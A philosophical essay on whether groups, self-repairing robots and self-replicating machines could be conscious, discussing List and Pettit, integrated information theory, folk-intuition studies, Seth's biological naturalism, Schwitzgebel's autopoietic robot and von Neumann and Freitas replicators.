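Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. Most judges accept p and most accept q, which together imply r, that the defendant is liable, yet most reject r. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes only on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, although only one judge in three thinks the defendant is liable.

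A better voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit turned the dilemma into an impossibility theorem, the first of many (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). Suppose a group has to judge two propositions and whether both are true. No procedure can at once accept every consistent combination of individual views, give every member equal weight, settle each proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

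Companies can run into the dilemma over several months. Suppose a board agrees to build a factory if demand is rising and the company can afford one. It votes in January that demand is rising and in March that the company can afford the factory. In June, most of the directors oppose building it, some because they never believed demand was rising and others because they never believed the company could afford it. The board can follow the June majority and contradict its earlier votes, or it can stay consistent and build a factory that most of its members don't want.

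List and Pettit argue that if a group chooses to keep its judgements consistent, we cannot infer them from what most of its members think. Pettit therefore says that such groups have "minds of their own". But he and List deny that markets or electorates hold attitudes, because the dispositions of individual investors and voters explain everything markets and electorates do.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends individualism by arguing that each member has a second intention, to support whatever the agreed procedure produces. If we know the three judges' votes and the court's rule, we can work out its verdict without mentioning a fourth mind. This seems right, though it is compatible with much of what List and Pettit say. The verdict still depends on the members, but in a more complicated way than by simple majority.

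*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests their view on the US Supreme Court, where legal scholars have found scores of these dilemmas. If the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should give its stated reasons the same weight whether or not most of its members accepted them. If its views are only those of its majority, reasons with majority support should count for more. In every known dilemma, lawyers took the Court's decision to be the outcome most of its members preferred, and the decisions were confusing precedents. The paper concludes that the dilemmas give no evidence of a group mind.

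The discursive dilemma is about how judgements fit together, so it has little bearing on experience. A spreadsheet could combine the directors' votes on each premise and produce a consistent conclusion that most of them reject, and nobody would think the spreadsheet felt anything. The same procedure is therefore weak evidence that a company has experiences, although a company whose board voted only on premises might be a better candidate than one whose board did not.

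### Agency without feeling

List also separates agency from experience, using a distinction drawn by David Chalmers. Being aware of something, in this sense, means having the information and being able to use and report it. List thinks groups can literally be aware. We can ask what the FBI knew during an investigation, and a university can even be asleep during the holidays, when its offices close and its email accounts send automatic replies, until an emergency such as a newspaper scandal wakes it up. None of this implies that it feels like anything to be the university.

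Inferring experience from awareness requires a principle that links what a system does to what, if anything, it feels, and List considers several. If every agent had experiences, so would some thermostats. If experience required thoughts about one's own mental states, a company could qualify, because it can review its own policies, but many animals might not. Global workspace theory connects consciousness with a central exchange that collects information from specialised systems and shares it with all of them. A company could have such an exchange, but List doubts that the theory explains why the information in it should be felt.

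A rule that only living brains have experiences would exclude companies. Christian List objects that this rule doesn't specify what matters about brains, and that it doesn't distinguish someone who is awake from someone in a coma. These are fair objections to a rule that only names which things are conscious. They apply less to biological naturalists such as Seth and Godfrey-Smith, who try to explain what living matter contributes and don't claim that every living brain is conscious.

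List relies instead on integrated information theory, and on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's simplified version of its measure, Φ. Imagine a system of switches, each of which is on or off, and divide it into two parts, A and B. Hold the switches in A fixed, set those in B at random, and measure in bits how unpredictable A's next state becomes. This quantity, EI(B→A), shows how much A depends on B. Measure EI(A→B) in the same way, and add them:

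EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Φ is the value of this sum for the division that makes the sum smallest relative to the size of the smaller part. A system therefore has a high Φ only if there is no easy place to divide it.

Suppose four switches stand in a ring and each copies its left-hand neighbour. If we cut the ring into two neighbouring pairs, each pair receives one unpredictable bit from the other, which makes two bits in total. No other cut gives a lower total relative to the size of the parts, so Φ is two. A ring of a thousand switches also has a Φ of two, because we can still cut it in two places. Adding more parts doesn't raise Φ if each one interacts only with its neighbours.

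List gives three reasons why organisations are easy to cut into parts. Departments depend far more on what happens inside them than on one another. If half of a board began voting at random, the other half would still behave in a fairly orderly way. And most of the processing in an organisation takes place inside individual heads, so a cut between people leaves nearly all of it intact. He concludes that a company's Φ is above zero but far below that of a rat or a mouse, so it has at most a tiny amount of experience. Under the exclusion postulate, it would have none, as long as each member's brain has a higher Φ than the company does.

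Nobody has measured Φ for a company, so this is an estimate, but the reasoning is plausible. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very different from their members'. List accepts that a science-fiction group might have a high Φ, so the disagreement is mostly about what is possible rather than about existing firms.

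A more serious doubt concerns the theory itself, because Aaronson has described a mathematical system that only crunches numbers and yet has a very high Φ. List replies that he needs only the claim that much experience requires a high Φ, which this system does not refute. The evidence for that claim comes from brains. The cortex seems to be much more integrated than the cerebellum, which has more neurons but apparently plays no part in consciousness. When a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, the response is also simpler in people who have lost consciousness. Extending this result to companies is difficult because we cannot independently check any company's experience. Bayne and colleagues found the same problem with every test of consciousness.

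List and Pettit conclude from the difference between agency and experience that an oil company should be responsible for its spills because it is an agent, but should have rights only so far as these protect or benefit individual people.

### What people say about companies

Many philosophers find the idea of a company with feelings absurd, and psychologists have studied whether other people agree. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate ten sentences about an invented business, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, report that the five sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while the five about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

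In a later experiment, Knobe and Prinz compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. They concluded that people accept that a company can regret something but not that it can feel regret, and that people therefore have a concept of experience even without studying philosophy.

Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" included what the regret was about. When they swapped this around in a study of 51 students, the gap disappeared or slightly reversed. The table combines the two sets of results.

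| | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Upset "about the court's recent ruling" | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Upset, no reason given | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| Regret about "its recent decision" | 6.1 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |
| Regret, no object given | 3.2 (Sytsma and Machery) | 2.8 (Knobe and Prinz) |

In each column, supplying a reason or an object raises the score by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In each row, "feeling" still lowers it, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. But the swap replaced one flaw with another, because each row compares different groups of people and "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence.

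Sytsma and Machery's next experiment was better controlled. They told 48 students about a stockbroker who describes depression as slowing down after a setback to reflect on mistakes. The students then rated the broker's remark that Acme "is depressed" or "is feeling depressed", and the average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0 respectively. Other researchers who balanced their sentences also found no difference, so there is now little reason to think that the word "feeling" has the effect that Knobe and Prinz reported.

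The original contrast between beliefs and experiences is more robust. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the ten-sentence experiment, the sentences about experiences averaged 2.4 and the others 6.0. But they doubt the difference has much to do with experience. They asked 22 other students to rate sentences about Acme's behaviour, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2 while "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7. People may find it strange to say that a company feels pain simply because a company cannot scream or wince.

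Culture also makes some difference. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) found that both Americans and people in Hong Kong attributed experiences to individuals more readily than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. As List notes, they concluded that the intuition that groups feel nothing is "to some extent, culturally specific". Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that, after two decades of such research, differences between populations look smaller than the early studies suggested.

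The intuition could be false even if people across cultures shared it. The participants were no better placed than philosophers to tell whether a company has experiences, and they could rate a sentence as weird without judging it false. Knobe's *Conflicting Intuitions* also presents evidence that, on many philosophical questions, the same person is drawn to two opposite answers. If that happens with group minds, Block cannot simply treat the sense of absurdity as evidence against a conscious nation.

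Surveys are better evidence about what people mean by words such as "pain" and "happy", and another of Knobe and Prinz's results bears on the dispute about life. They asked people whether a chair could feel happy or sad if a sorceress had enchanted it so that it could think, plan and complain. The average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. The chair presumably doesn't metabolise, so people don't seem to treat metabolism as part of what it means to feel something. This counts against the claim that a lifeless thing with feelings is a contradiction in terms, but because the chair works by magic, it doesn't affect the weaker claim that the laws of nature rule such things out.

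Not being an organism therefore probably doesn't explain the corporation's low score. Knobe describes research in which people attributed plenty of thought but little feeling to God, the same pattern as in their judgements about Google. He adds that nobody has a theory that explains the whole pattern.

### Are group minds the same kind of thing as ours?

In the volume edited by Fonseca and Cichoski, Robert Rupert argues that even if we speak of group minds, we have no good reason to think that they belong to the same natural kind as individual minds. A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, such as gold. Rupert rejects an argument close to List's, that since social scientists refer to the mental states of groups, these states exist. He also rejects the argument that groups and individuals process information in similar ways. He replies that neither argument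 gives us a way to establish that a group's belief is the same type of state as a person's.

Rupert defines a cognitive system as a set of mechanisms that regularly work together. He measures this by the probability that one mechanism contributes to a piece of cognition, given that others do. A person's eyesight, memory and grasp of language work together in shopping, driving and arguing. A company's lawyers and chemists, by contrast, may work together on a patent and then have no contact for months. Rupert concludes that supporters of group minds have not shown that groups meet this standard.

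A workshop run by five people who do everything together might come closer to meeting this standard, so it doesn't rule out group minds in general. But the argument does weaken the inference from agency to experience. Our own beliefs and intentions belong to minds that also feel things. If a company's beliefs and intentions are a different kind of state, our own case gives us no reason to expect that the company feels anything.

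### How many minds?

*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Sophie Nelson, questions an assumption that both sides usually share, that people come in whole numbers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that with some possible minds, it could make sense to count two and three-quarters people in a conference room.

The main example in Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, comes from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a central computer is connected to many bodies. In the paper's version, the bodies are robots. Suppose the computer registers what one robot is sensing. This is introspection if the computer and robot form a single mind, and communication if they are two minds. A slow connection that carries only short messages looks like communication, and a fast one that shares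 everything looks like introspection. For many connections in between, nothing seems to determine which it is, or therefore whether there is one mind or several. The paper concludes that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, examines the principle that makes this hard to accept. If experiences A and B belong to a single subject at one time, and so do B and C, then it seems A and C must too. Without this principle, minds could overlap. A robot's pain might be united with the computer's thoughts and also with the robot's view of the room, even though the thoughts and the view were not united with each other.

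It is very hard to imagine what this would be like, because our own experience seems either to include something or not to. Schwitzgebel suspects that minds come in neat bundles, one to a body, only because of an accident of vertebrate biology. If so, our imagination is a poor guide to minds with a different structure. The argument answers the objection that nobody could say how many group minds there were, but it gives us no reason to think that any company has a mind.

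Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises the question of whether a corporate merger reduces the number of conscious beings. A merger has an exact legal date, but the two workforces may take years to share information and decisions. If both companies had experiences that depended on such sharing, there might be no moment at which two minds became one.

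Someone who thinks that only living things have experiences could try to avoid the problem by counting living bodies. Neither company is a living body, so the merger would leave the number of minds unchanged. But Schwitzgebel's other examples of subjects that may be hard to count include living beings, such as octopuses, twins joined at the head and patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Such a patient has a single metabolism whether he has one stream of experience or two.

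## Robots that repair and rebuild themselves

A robot has no living members, unlike a city, a company or a bee colony, so a robot with experiences would be a counterexample to the claim that experience requires metabolism in Boden's strong sense. Nobody knows of such a robot. But some robots can already replace their own parts, and a more capable one might meet several of the conditions that biological naturalists use to exclude machines.

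### Why Seth thinks life matters

A program can run on many different computers because engineers keep software separate from hardware. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth argues that brains have no such division, so we can't assume that a different material could do what a brain does. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste left by their own metabolism. Seth concludes that a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism.

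That conclusion is too strong. A silicon device could fire at the right moments by using a small circuit to estimate how much waste a real neuron would have built up. The device would have no waste to clear, but the neurons around it would receive the same signals. Making the estimate accurate enough might be impossible in practice, which is a good reason to distrust stories about perfect artificial neurons. Still, the example shows only that metabolism affects when neurons fire, not that producing the same firing in a different way would change or remove the experience.

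Seth's second argument concerns energy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a computation "mortal" if it depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends with it. Ordinary programs are immortal, since we can copy them to a new machine when the old one breaks. But immortality takes a lot of energy, because the computer has to keep correcting errors in its 1s and 0s. Brains use very little energy, and Seth infers that if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. If so, an ordinary computer could simulate what a brain does, but only by carrying out different computations.

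A system can depend on its particular hardware without being alive. Seth himself mentions Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on natural selection to configure computer chips. Some of the chips worked only at a certain room temperature. Their behaviour was inseparable from their material, but nobody would call them alive. If experience requires mortal computation, an unusual chip might be capable of experience even though a laptop is not.

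His third argument is the most relevant to experience. If the brain's guesses about the body help control the body, while its guesses about the outside world mainly help it find out what is there, this may explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad, while we see objects in space. He adds that the drive to stay alive extends into every neuron, which must constantly rebuild itself.

The first part of Seth's account plausibly explains why emotions feel good or bad, assuming they feel like anything. But a robot could also use predictions to keep its battery charged and its motors cool. Seth needs the part about cells to exclude the robot, and he says much less about why a cell's upkeep should affect what the whole animal feels.

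*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a review of the article, reports Leonard Dung's outline of Seth's argument, which is that only living things can have a certain feature, consciousness requires that feature, and so only living things can be conscious. In his reply to Seth, Dung complains that Seth gives little reason to accept the second premise, and this complaint seems right. In another reply, Matthias Michel objects that we also digest food, fight infections and sleep dreamlessly because of our living bodies, so autopoiesis does not separate conscious states from unconscious ones. This is a good objection to the claim that autopoiesis is sufficient for experience, but not to the claim that it is necessary.

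### What Seth leaves open

Seth admits that he has no decisive argument that life is necessary for consciousness, and says that his case does not rule out artificial consciousness altogether. He leaves it to others to say in what sense a conscious machine would have to be alive.

Seth grants that a robot that had to find energy and stay in one piece could really regulate itself, but he denies that this would be autopoiesis. He thinks engineered cells come closest to artificial autopoiesis, though biologists have so far only modified existing cells, not made new ones from scratch. He also allows that the special properties of living matter might be patterns of organisation at a finer scale, which other materials could share. Life would still matter, he says, because of those properties. So on his view, a robot's chances of being conscious depend partly on how much of itself it has to produce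 before it counts as alive.

### Schwitzgebel's robot

Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think that consciousness requires autopoiesis. He argues in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) that even if it does, engineers could build an autopoietic robot with fairly ordinary technology.

His imaginary robot runs on solar power and walks towards light when its charge is low. It predicts where the light is, and uses a gyroscope and tilt detectors to stay upright on two legs. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power.

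When the robot detects a fault, for example in the upper part of its left leg, it orders a replacement. It scans the new part on delivery and sends it on only if it is compatible. It then releases the damaged module and fits the new one. Because it has three processors, it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives.

A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. Sensors inside the shell detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged sections. Some deliveries are fakes that look right or carry the right label but would ruin the robot if it installed them. As the fakes improve, the robot has to get better at spotting them.

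This robot does far more for itself than Grey Walter's tortoises, which could recharge but not repair themselves. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building it, and nothing in the description seems to require unknown science.

### Does the robot make itself?

Schwitzgebel's robot repairs its boundary and keeps out what doesn't belong inside. But an autopoietic system also has to produce its own components, and a factory makes the robot's legs, processors and shell.

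Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on things they cannot make, such as vitamins and some amino acids, and may even order them online. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person's cells link amino acids into thousands of different proteins, whereas the robot receives a leg and uses it as a leg. The robot is more like a patient who receives a donated kidney, and we would not say that the patient had produced the kidney.

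He also imagines that each leg arrives in three pieces, which the robot joins together. This version is harder to dismiss, because production in Zeleny's simulation consists of a catalyst joining two units of raw material. If that illustrates autopoiesis, joining the pieces of a leg might count as production too, and the robot, unlike the simulation, has a physical body. But for the network to regenerate itself, the robot would also have to assemble whatever it uses for joining, such as its hands. Zeleny's simulation has a similar gap, because nothing in it makes the catalyst.

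The robot does worse by Boden's standard. It stores its own energy, so it metabolises in her middle sense. But the strong sense requires a body to produce its own materials, and this robot makes none of its plastic or metal. To meet the condition, it would have to take in something like ore, oil or scrap and turn it into wire, casing and chips, instead of having parts delivered.

Another possible objection is that autopoietic systems regenerate themselves continually, while a robot that has no faults for a month replaces nothing that month. Schwitzgebel doubts that this matters, but he imagines a robot in an acidic environment that keeps eating away its shell, while small tubes release fresh lacquer from a refillable bag. This answers the timing objection, though the lacquer is one more material that the robot doesn't make itself. It is also doubtful that experience requires continuous repair,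 since a person's feelings would probably survive a short pause in it.

The robot also doesn't maintain itself at several levels, as people do when their cells, organs and whole bodies each maintain themselves. Schwitzgebel doubts that autopoiesis requires this, and bacteria are evidence for his view, since they are standard examples of autopoiesis and contain no smaller living units. Levels might still matter for experience if Seth is right about what happens inside neurons. Schwitzgebel suggests giving the robot subsystems that maintain themselves in the same way, so that a leg might order its own screws. Self-maintenance would still stop at some level, because a screw can't repair itself, but the same is true of a cell, whose protein molecules can't repair themselves either.

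He even thinks one could argue that an ordinary desktop computer is partly autopoietic, since it draws power, corrects errors, blocks viruses and sometimes prompts its owner to install new hardware. The robot is a better example. By the standard applied to the computer, a car with a dashboard warning light might also be partly autopoietic, and the concept would no longer do much to distinguish living things from nonliving ones.

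So the robot is autopoietic on a loose reading of the term but not on a strict one. To support the loose reading, Schwitzgebel quotes Maturana and Varela's remark that a machine's organisation specifies the relations among its components, not the components' other properties. This is good evidence that they would not have excluded plastic and metal. But they also held that anything autopoietic in physical space is alive. If the robot qualified, it would be alive by their definition. If it also had experiences, that would refute the claim that no robot can have them, but not the claim that only living things do.

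### Robots that take in parts

Engineers have already built robots that can do some of this. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, describe modular robots that grow by attaching other modules to themselves. They count growth as robot metabolism if the robot uses its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components, and receives nothing from outside except energy, robots and robot parts.

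Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280-gram motorised bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. The magnets at its ends turn freely, so links can join at many angles. The team used seven links on a course 3.9 metres long. Three links formed a triangle and another three formed a three-pointed star, and the triangle then attached itself to the star. The combined robot crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cylinder and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

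In another experiment, the robot replaced its walking stick. Each link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery runs low. After the robot had attached itself to a new link, the team triggered this sequence in the old stick, which fell off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new link and walked on. Because each link carries its own battery, a fresh one supplies both material and energy, somewhat like food.

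People steered the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment, either by sending commands to single links or by starting preprogrammed movements. Wyder and colleagues report that they also adjusted the course over 37 attempts at folding the robot into a tetrahedron, for example by moving the cylinder and flattening the carpet. The robot first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In a later experiment, a finished robot stood on a platform and lifted other links through a slot so that they could form a second tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to work out how to do this, and succeeded in three of ten attempts with the final set-up.

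To find out what the links might do without an operator, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The shape that combines a triangle and a star appeared in 44.3 percent of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. The team argues that a tetrahedron would have appeared with enough time, because one formed in the physical experiments. But an operator's success shows that the shape is possible, not how long chance would take to produce it.

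They report that the walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5 percent faster going down a ten-degree slope. The last column of the table shows their measurements converted to centimetres per minute.

| Shape | Body lengths per step | Seconds per step | Speed (cm per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.207 | 36 | 9.7 |
| Triangle | 0.057 | 36 | 2.3 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.267 | 36 | 10.9 |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 0.198 | 16 | 18.2 |

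The robot covered less ground per step with the stick, but took more than twice as many steps. Its speed also varied a lot, and the team left out stretches in which a robot got stuck or wandered off the course. Growing did not always make the robots faster. A triangle was much slower than a single link, but it can steer around obstacles instead of only crawling forwards and backwards.

This is metabolism in a loose sense. The robots have their own energy, as Boden's middle sense requires, but they add parts to their bodies intact, without breaking them down or building new materials from them.

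The links also have no cameras or similar sensors to find one another, so the operator had to notice what the robot needed. Wyder says in Columbia Engineering's announcement that truly autonomous robots must sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves, but people did the thinking in these experiments. A robot tortoise from 1950 was more independent in one way, because it found its own charger when its battery ran low.

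A robot that combined the tortoise's circuit with a body made of Truss Links would be a crude version of Schwitzgebel's robot. Like the tortoise, it would not need to feel anything to behave as it does. If it felt nothing, then replacing one's own parts would not be sufficient for experience.

### Kleiner's dilemma

If engineers built Schwitzgebel's robot, biological naturalists would face the dilemma that Kleiner describes. They could call the robot alive, or make their definition of life stricter and risk defining life as whatever machines can't yet do. The problem is general, because engineers can probably meet any condition that concerns what a system does. AI researchers already use predictive processing and the free-energy principle, some experimental chips work in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind.

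Kleiner's solution starts from Putnam's functionalism about pain. Putnam described the organisation that pain requires as a probabilistic automaton, roughly a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend on its inputs. Kleiner allows any mathematical description in place of the automaton. This broader functionalism requires, among other things, that everything capable of pain fit one kind of description. Kleiner defines biological naturalism as the claim that no description meets all the requirements. If he is right that engineers need a description of whatever they build, then under biological naturalism no machine would be conscious simply because they had built it to the right design.

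This definition has no list of biological properties that would need revising when someone builds a new machine. But it also doesn't mention life, so even a conscious laptop would be compatible with it, as long as conscious beings had no single description in common.

Kleiner also keeps Putnam's rule that a thing capable of pain cannot have parts capable of pain. Suppose pain is entirely a matter of computation, but both bees and swarms of bees can feel it. The rule would then be false, no description would meet all of Putnam's requirements, and biological naturalism would be true by Kleiner's definition. Kleiner could fix this by dropping the rule. A more serious problem is that his definition rules out any general mathematical theory of consciousness. Seth, who hopes to explain consciousness partly through the mathematics of free energy, has little reason to accept that.

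Seth's simpler answer is to accept that some machines might one day be alive. This is awkward only if the conditions for life are so easy to meet that a robot with spare parts would qualify. Godfrey-Smith doesn't discuss this dilemma in his commentary on Seth, but he does claim that biological naturalism doesn't need an ambitious theory of prediction. If he is right, its defenders can drop one of the conditions that software already meets. They could rely instead on metabolism and the way neurons change with use, as Godfrey-Smith did in 2016, and these would be much harder to build.

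The difficulty of building something is not evidence that experience depends on it. The review that reports Dung's outline makes a similar point about Seth, who could insist on versions of autopoiesis or prediction that only living things have, but would then need to explain why consciousness requires them.

### Two kinds of biological naturalism

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two reasons for denying that computers could be conscious. The first is that they will never be able to do something that consciousness requires. For example, perhaps only a system with a metabolism could see, learn and move as flexibly as a frog. The second is that even a computer-controlled frog that did all this would feel nothing, because consciousness depends on fine details of biology that the machine lacks.

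We can use robots to test the first view. Its defenders have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. Schwitzgebel points out that the leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own states or combining large amounts of information, seem like things a computer could do. This view is also more likely than the second to need ad hoc revisions, since its defenders have to name another ability whenever computers acquire the last one.

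No behaviour could refute the second view, so it avoids this problem. Seth mostly holds this view. He thinks that simulating intelligent behaviour can amount to being intelligent, though he suspects that simulation may not achieve some biological forms of intelligence. Schwitzgebel objects that this view makes consciousness psychologically unimportant, because two systems could learn, talk and plan equally well even if only one were conscious. He does not rule this out but thinks it needs an argument.

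I don't think the view implies that consciousness is unimportant. A hummingbird needs its wings to hover, even though a helicopter can hover without them. Similarly, a frog might need feeling to do something that a machine can do another way. A defender of the view would still have to explain why the frog's way involves feeling and the machine's does not.

Schwitzgebel's other objection, which he developed with Jeremy Pober, is that intelligent beings have plausibly evolved from many different materials elsewhere in the universe, and it would be odd if only those built like us were conscious. This is a good reason not to require carbon or the particular amino acids found on Earth, but a much weaker reason not to require life, because aliens that evolved would presumably be alive. Schwitzgebel asks why computer chips should be too different once we have accepted so many other differences.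 A biological naturalist could answer that chips, unlike the aliens, do not make their own bodies, but this doesn't explain why making one's own body should matter to experience.

### A stricter idea of self-production

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, try to say exactly where the line is, using the biologist Robert Rosen's idea that living things are "closed to efficient causation". Roughly, this means that whatever makes or repairs a part of the system must itself be a product of the system. An organism can take in food from outside, for example, but it must make the enzymes that process the food. Schwitzgebel's robot fails this test because a factory made the arm that it can use to fit a new leg.

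The condition also makes it easier to answer his comparison with human diets. Amino acids from food are raw material, so eating them doesn't break the closure. Vitamins are harder to account for, because many help enzymes work. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that the body usually has to convert a vitamin into its working form first.

Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that closure is all or nothing, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that nobody could reach it by gradually adding parts to a machine. That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. A chain either forms a closed loop or it doesn't, yet adding a last link can close it. The first cells also came from nonliving chemistry, so closed systems can arise from ones that are not closed. If "machine" means something whose organisation comes from outside, then no machine can be closed, but this is true by definition and does not limit what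 people can build.

Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Their condition is precise enough that nobody would have to revise it after each advance in robotics, which answers half of Kleiner's dilemma. Bishop and Nasuto would have to accept the other half and call a machine that met the condition alive.

They think closure matters because a living body has a stake in its own survival. Hunger matters to the body itself, whether or not an observer interprets it as a need. Here they again move from mattering to feeling, a step Thompson did not find good enough reason to accept for bacteria. They also argue that a simulation of a storm is not a storm. That is a fair point about software that only simulates a metabolism, but Schwitzgebel's robot actually replaces its leg.

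Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend the view that consciousness requires life. They treat experience as fundamental and the physical world as the way experience appears, and they hold that a conscious subject always appears as a living body that produces itself. They also distinguish feeling something from undergoing it. A patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic undergoes the loss without feeling it. They identify consciousness with undergoing, which they say continues even in dreamless sleep. If a machine felt something without undergoing anything, they argue, we would need a different word for its state.

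That definition makes it unsurprising that only living things are conscious, but the dispute about robots is over whether being one could feel like anything. A robot that felt pain without being alive would show that experience does not require life, whatever we called its pain.

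## Self-replicating probes and programs

In one story, René Descartes tells Queen Christina of Sweden that animals are machines, and she replies that she has never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. In another version, she orders him to make a clock reproduce. The anecdote is probably invented. *Animals and Machines*, a history of such ideas, traces it only to 1924, although the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle made much the same joke in a letter of 1683.

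The joke is about whether animals are machines, and it leaves open whether a watch that had offspring would feel anything. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley imagined such a watch, with a mould or a set of tools inside for making another. Most people would expect Paley's watch to feel no more than an ordinary one. Machines like this are useful for asking what reproduction contributes to experience, because reproduction is hard to separate from the rest of an animal's life. Even a sterile animal has parents and dividing cells.

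### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. *From Idea to Reality* describes his design, which has three units and a tape that holds a coded description of a machine. The building unit reads the description and constructs that machine from parts in its surroundings. The copying unit makes a second tape without interpreting the first. The control unit coordinates the other two so that the new machine gets the new tape.

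If the tape describes the three units themselves, the machine reproduces. Let A, B and C be the builder, the copier and the controller, and let φ(X) be a tape that describes X. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The machine has to both read the tape and copy it. If it only copied the tape, it would end up with two tapes and one machine. If it only read the tape, the new machine would have no tape and could not reproduce. Describing the tape on the tape would not help, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Copying avoids this because the copier works in the same way whatever the tape describes. Living cells also read their DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide.

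Von Neumann also wanted his machines to evolve. The tape can also describe a device, D, that does some other job. An error in that part of the tape gives the offspring a different D, and later generations inherit the change while A, B and C still work. He regarded crystal growth as a trivial kind of reproduction because crystals cannot pass on changes in this way.

He completed a detailed design only for a machine on a grid, where each square can be in one of a small number of states. The machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995. The grid has no energy and no conservation of matter, so the machine can make parts out of nothing and reproduce without any metabolism of its own. It also cannot repair itself.

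### A probe that builds probes

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Robert Freitas (1980) worked out what a replicating spacecraft might need. The probe would take about 50 years to reach a nearby star, where it would orbit a small moon of a planet like Jupiter. It would land a 443-tonne "seed" of robots and computers on that moon. Over 500 years the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would spend the next 500 years building one new probe with its own seed.

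The seed grows exponentially because the machines it makes help to make more machines. Freitas gives its mass after *t* years as

M(t) = M₀eˣᵗ

where M₀ is 443 tonnes and *x* is about 0.0133 a year. The mass therefore doubles about every 52 years, and after 500 years it is about 780 times as large. If the seed began building the new probe at once, without first making more machines, the job would take 390,000 years.

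The factory would contain 13 kinds of robot, including miners, chemists, fabricators and "wardens" that make repairs. Freitas claims that together they perform all the functions of a living system. Six memory stores hold the instructions, and the robots bury three of them on the far side of the moon in case of an accident. No store contains a full description of itself. Instead, as in von Neumann's design, a computer copies the contents into blank stores for the next probe.

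The physicist Frank Tipler made such probes famous by using them to argue that there are no other intelligent species in the galaxy. Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) reports that he at first overlooked Freitas's earlier work but later corrected the omission. Tipler reasoned that any species engaged in interstellar communication would eventually build self-replicating machines, and would have to pay for only a few probes because these would make the rest from local materials. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) gives his estimate that they could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. We see no such probes, so he concluded that nobody has sent any. Carl Sagan and William Newman called this reasoning "solipsistic" in 1983 because it treats our own species as a unique exception. Tipler's argument does not depend on whether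 the probes feel anything.

### Closure

Tipler's argument also assumes that a probe can make all of its own parts. Engineers call this closure. In *The Next Evolution*, a machine has production closure if it can make all its components, and material closure if it can also collect all the raw materials from its surroundings. Freitas and Merkle add that a replicator must generate enough energy in the right forms and control the whole process. They point out that American industry as a whole already makes everything it consists of. The difficulty is fitting something comparable into a spacecraft.

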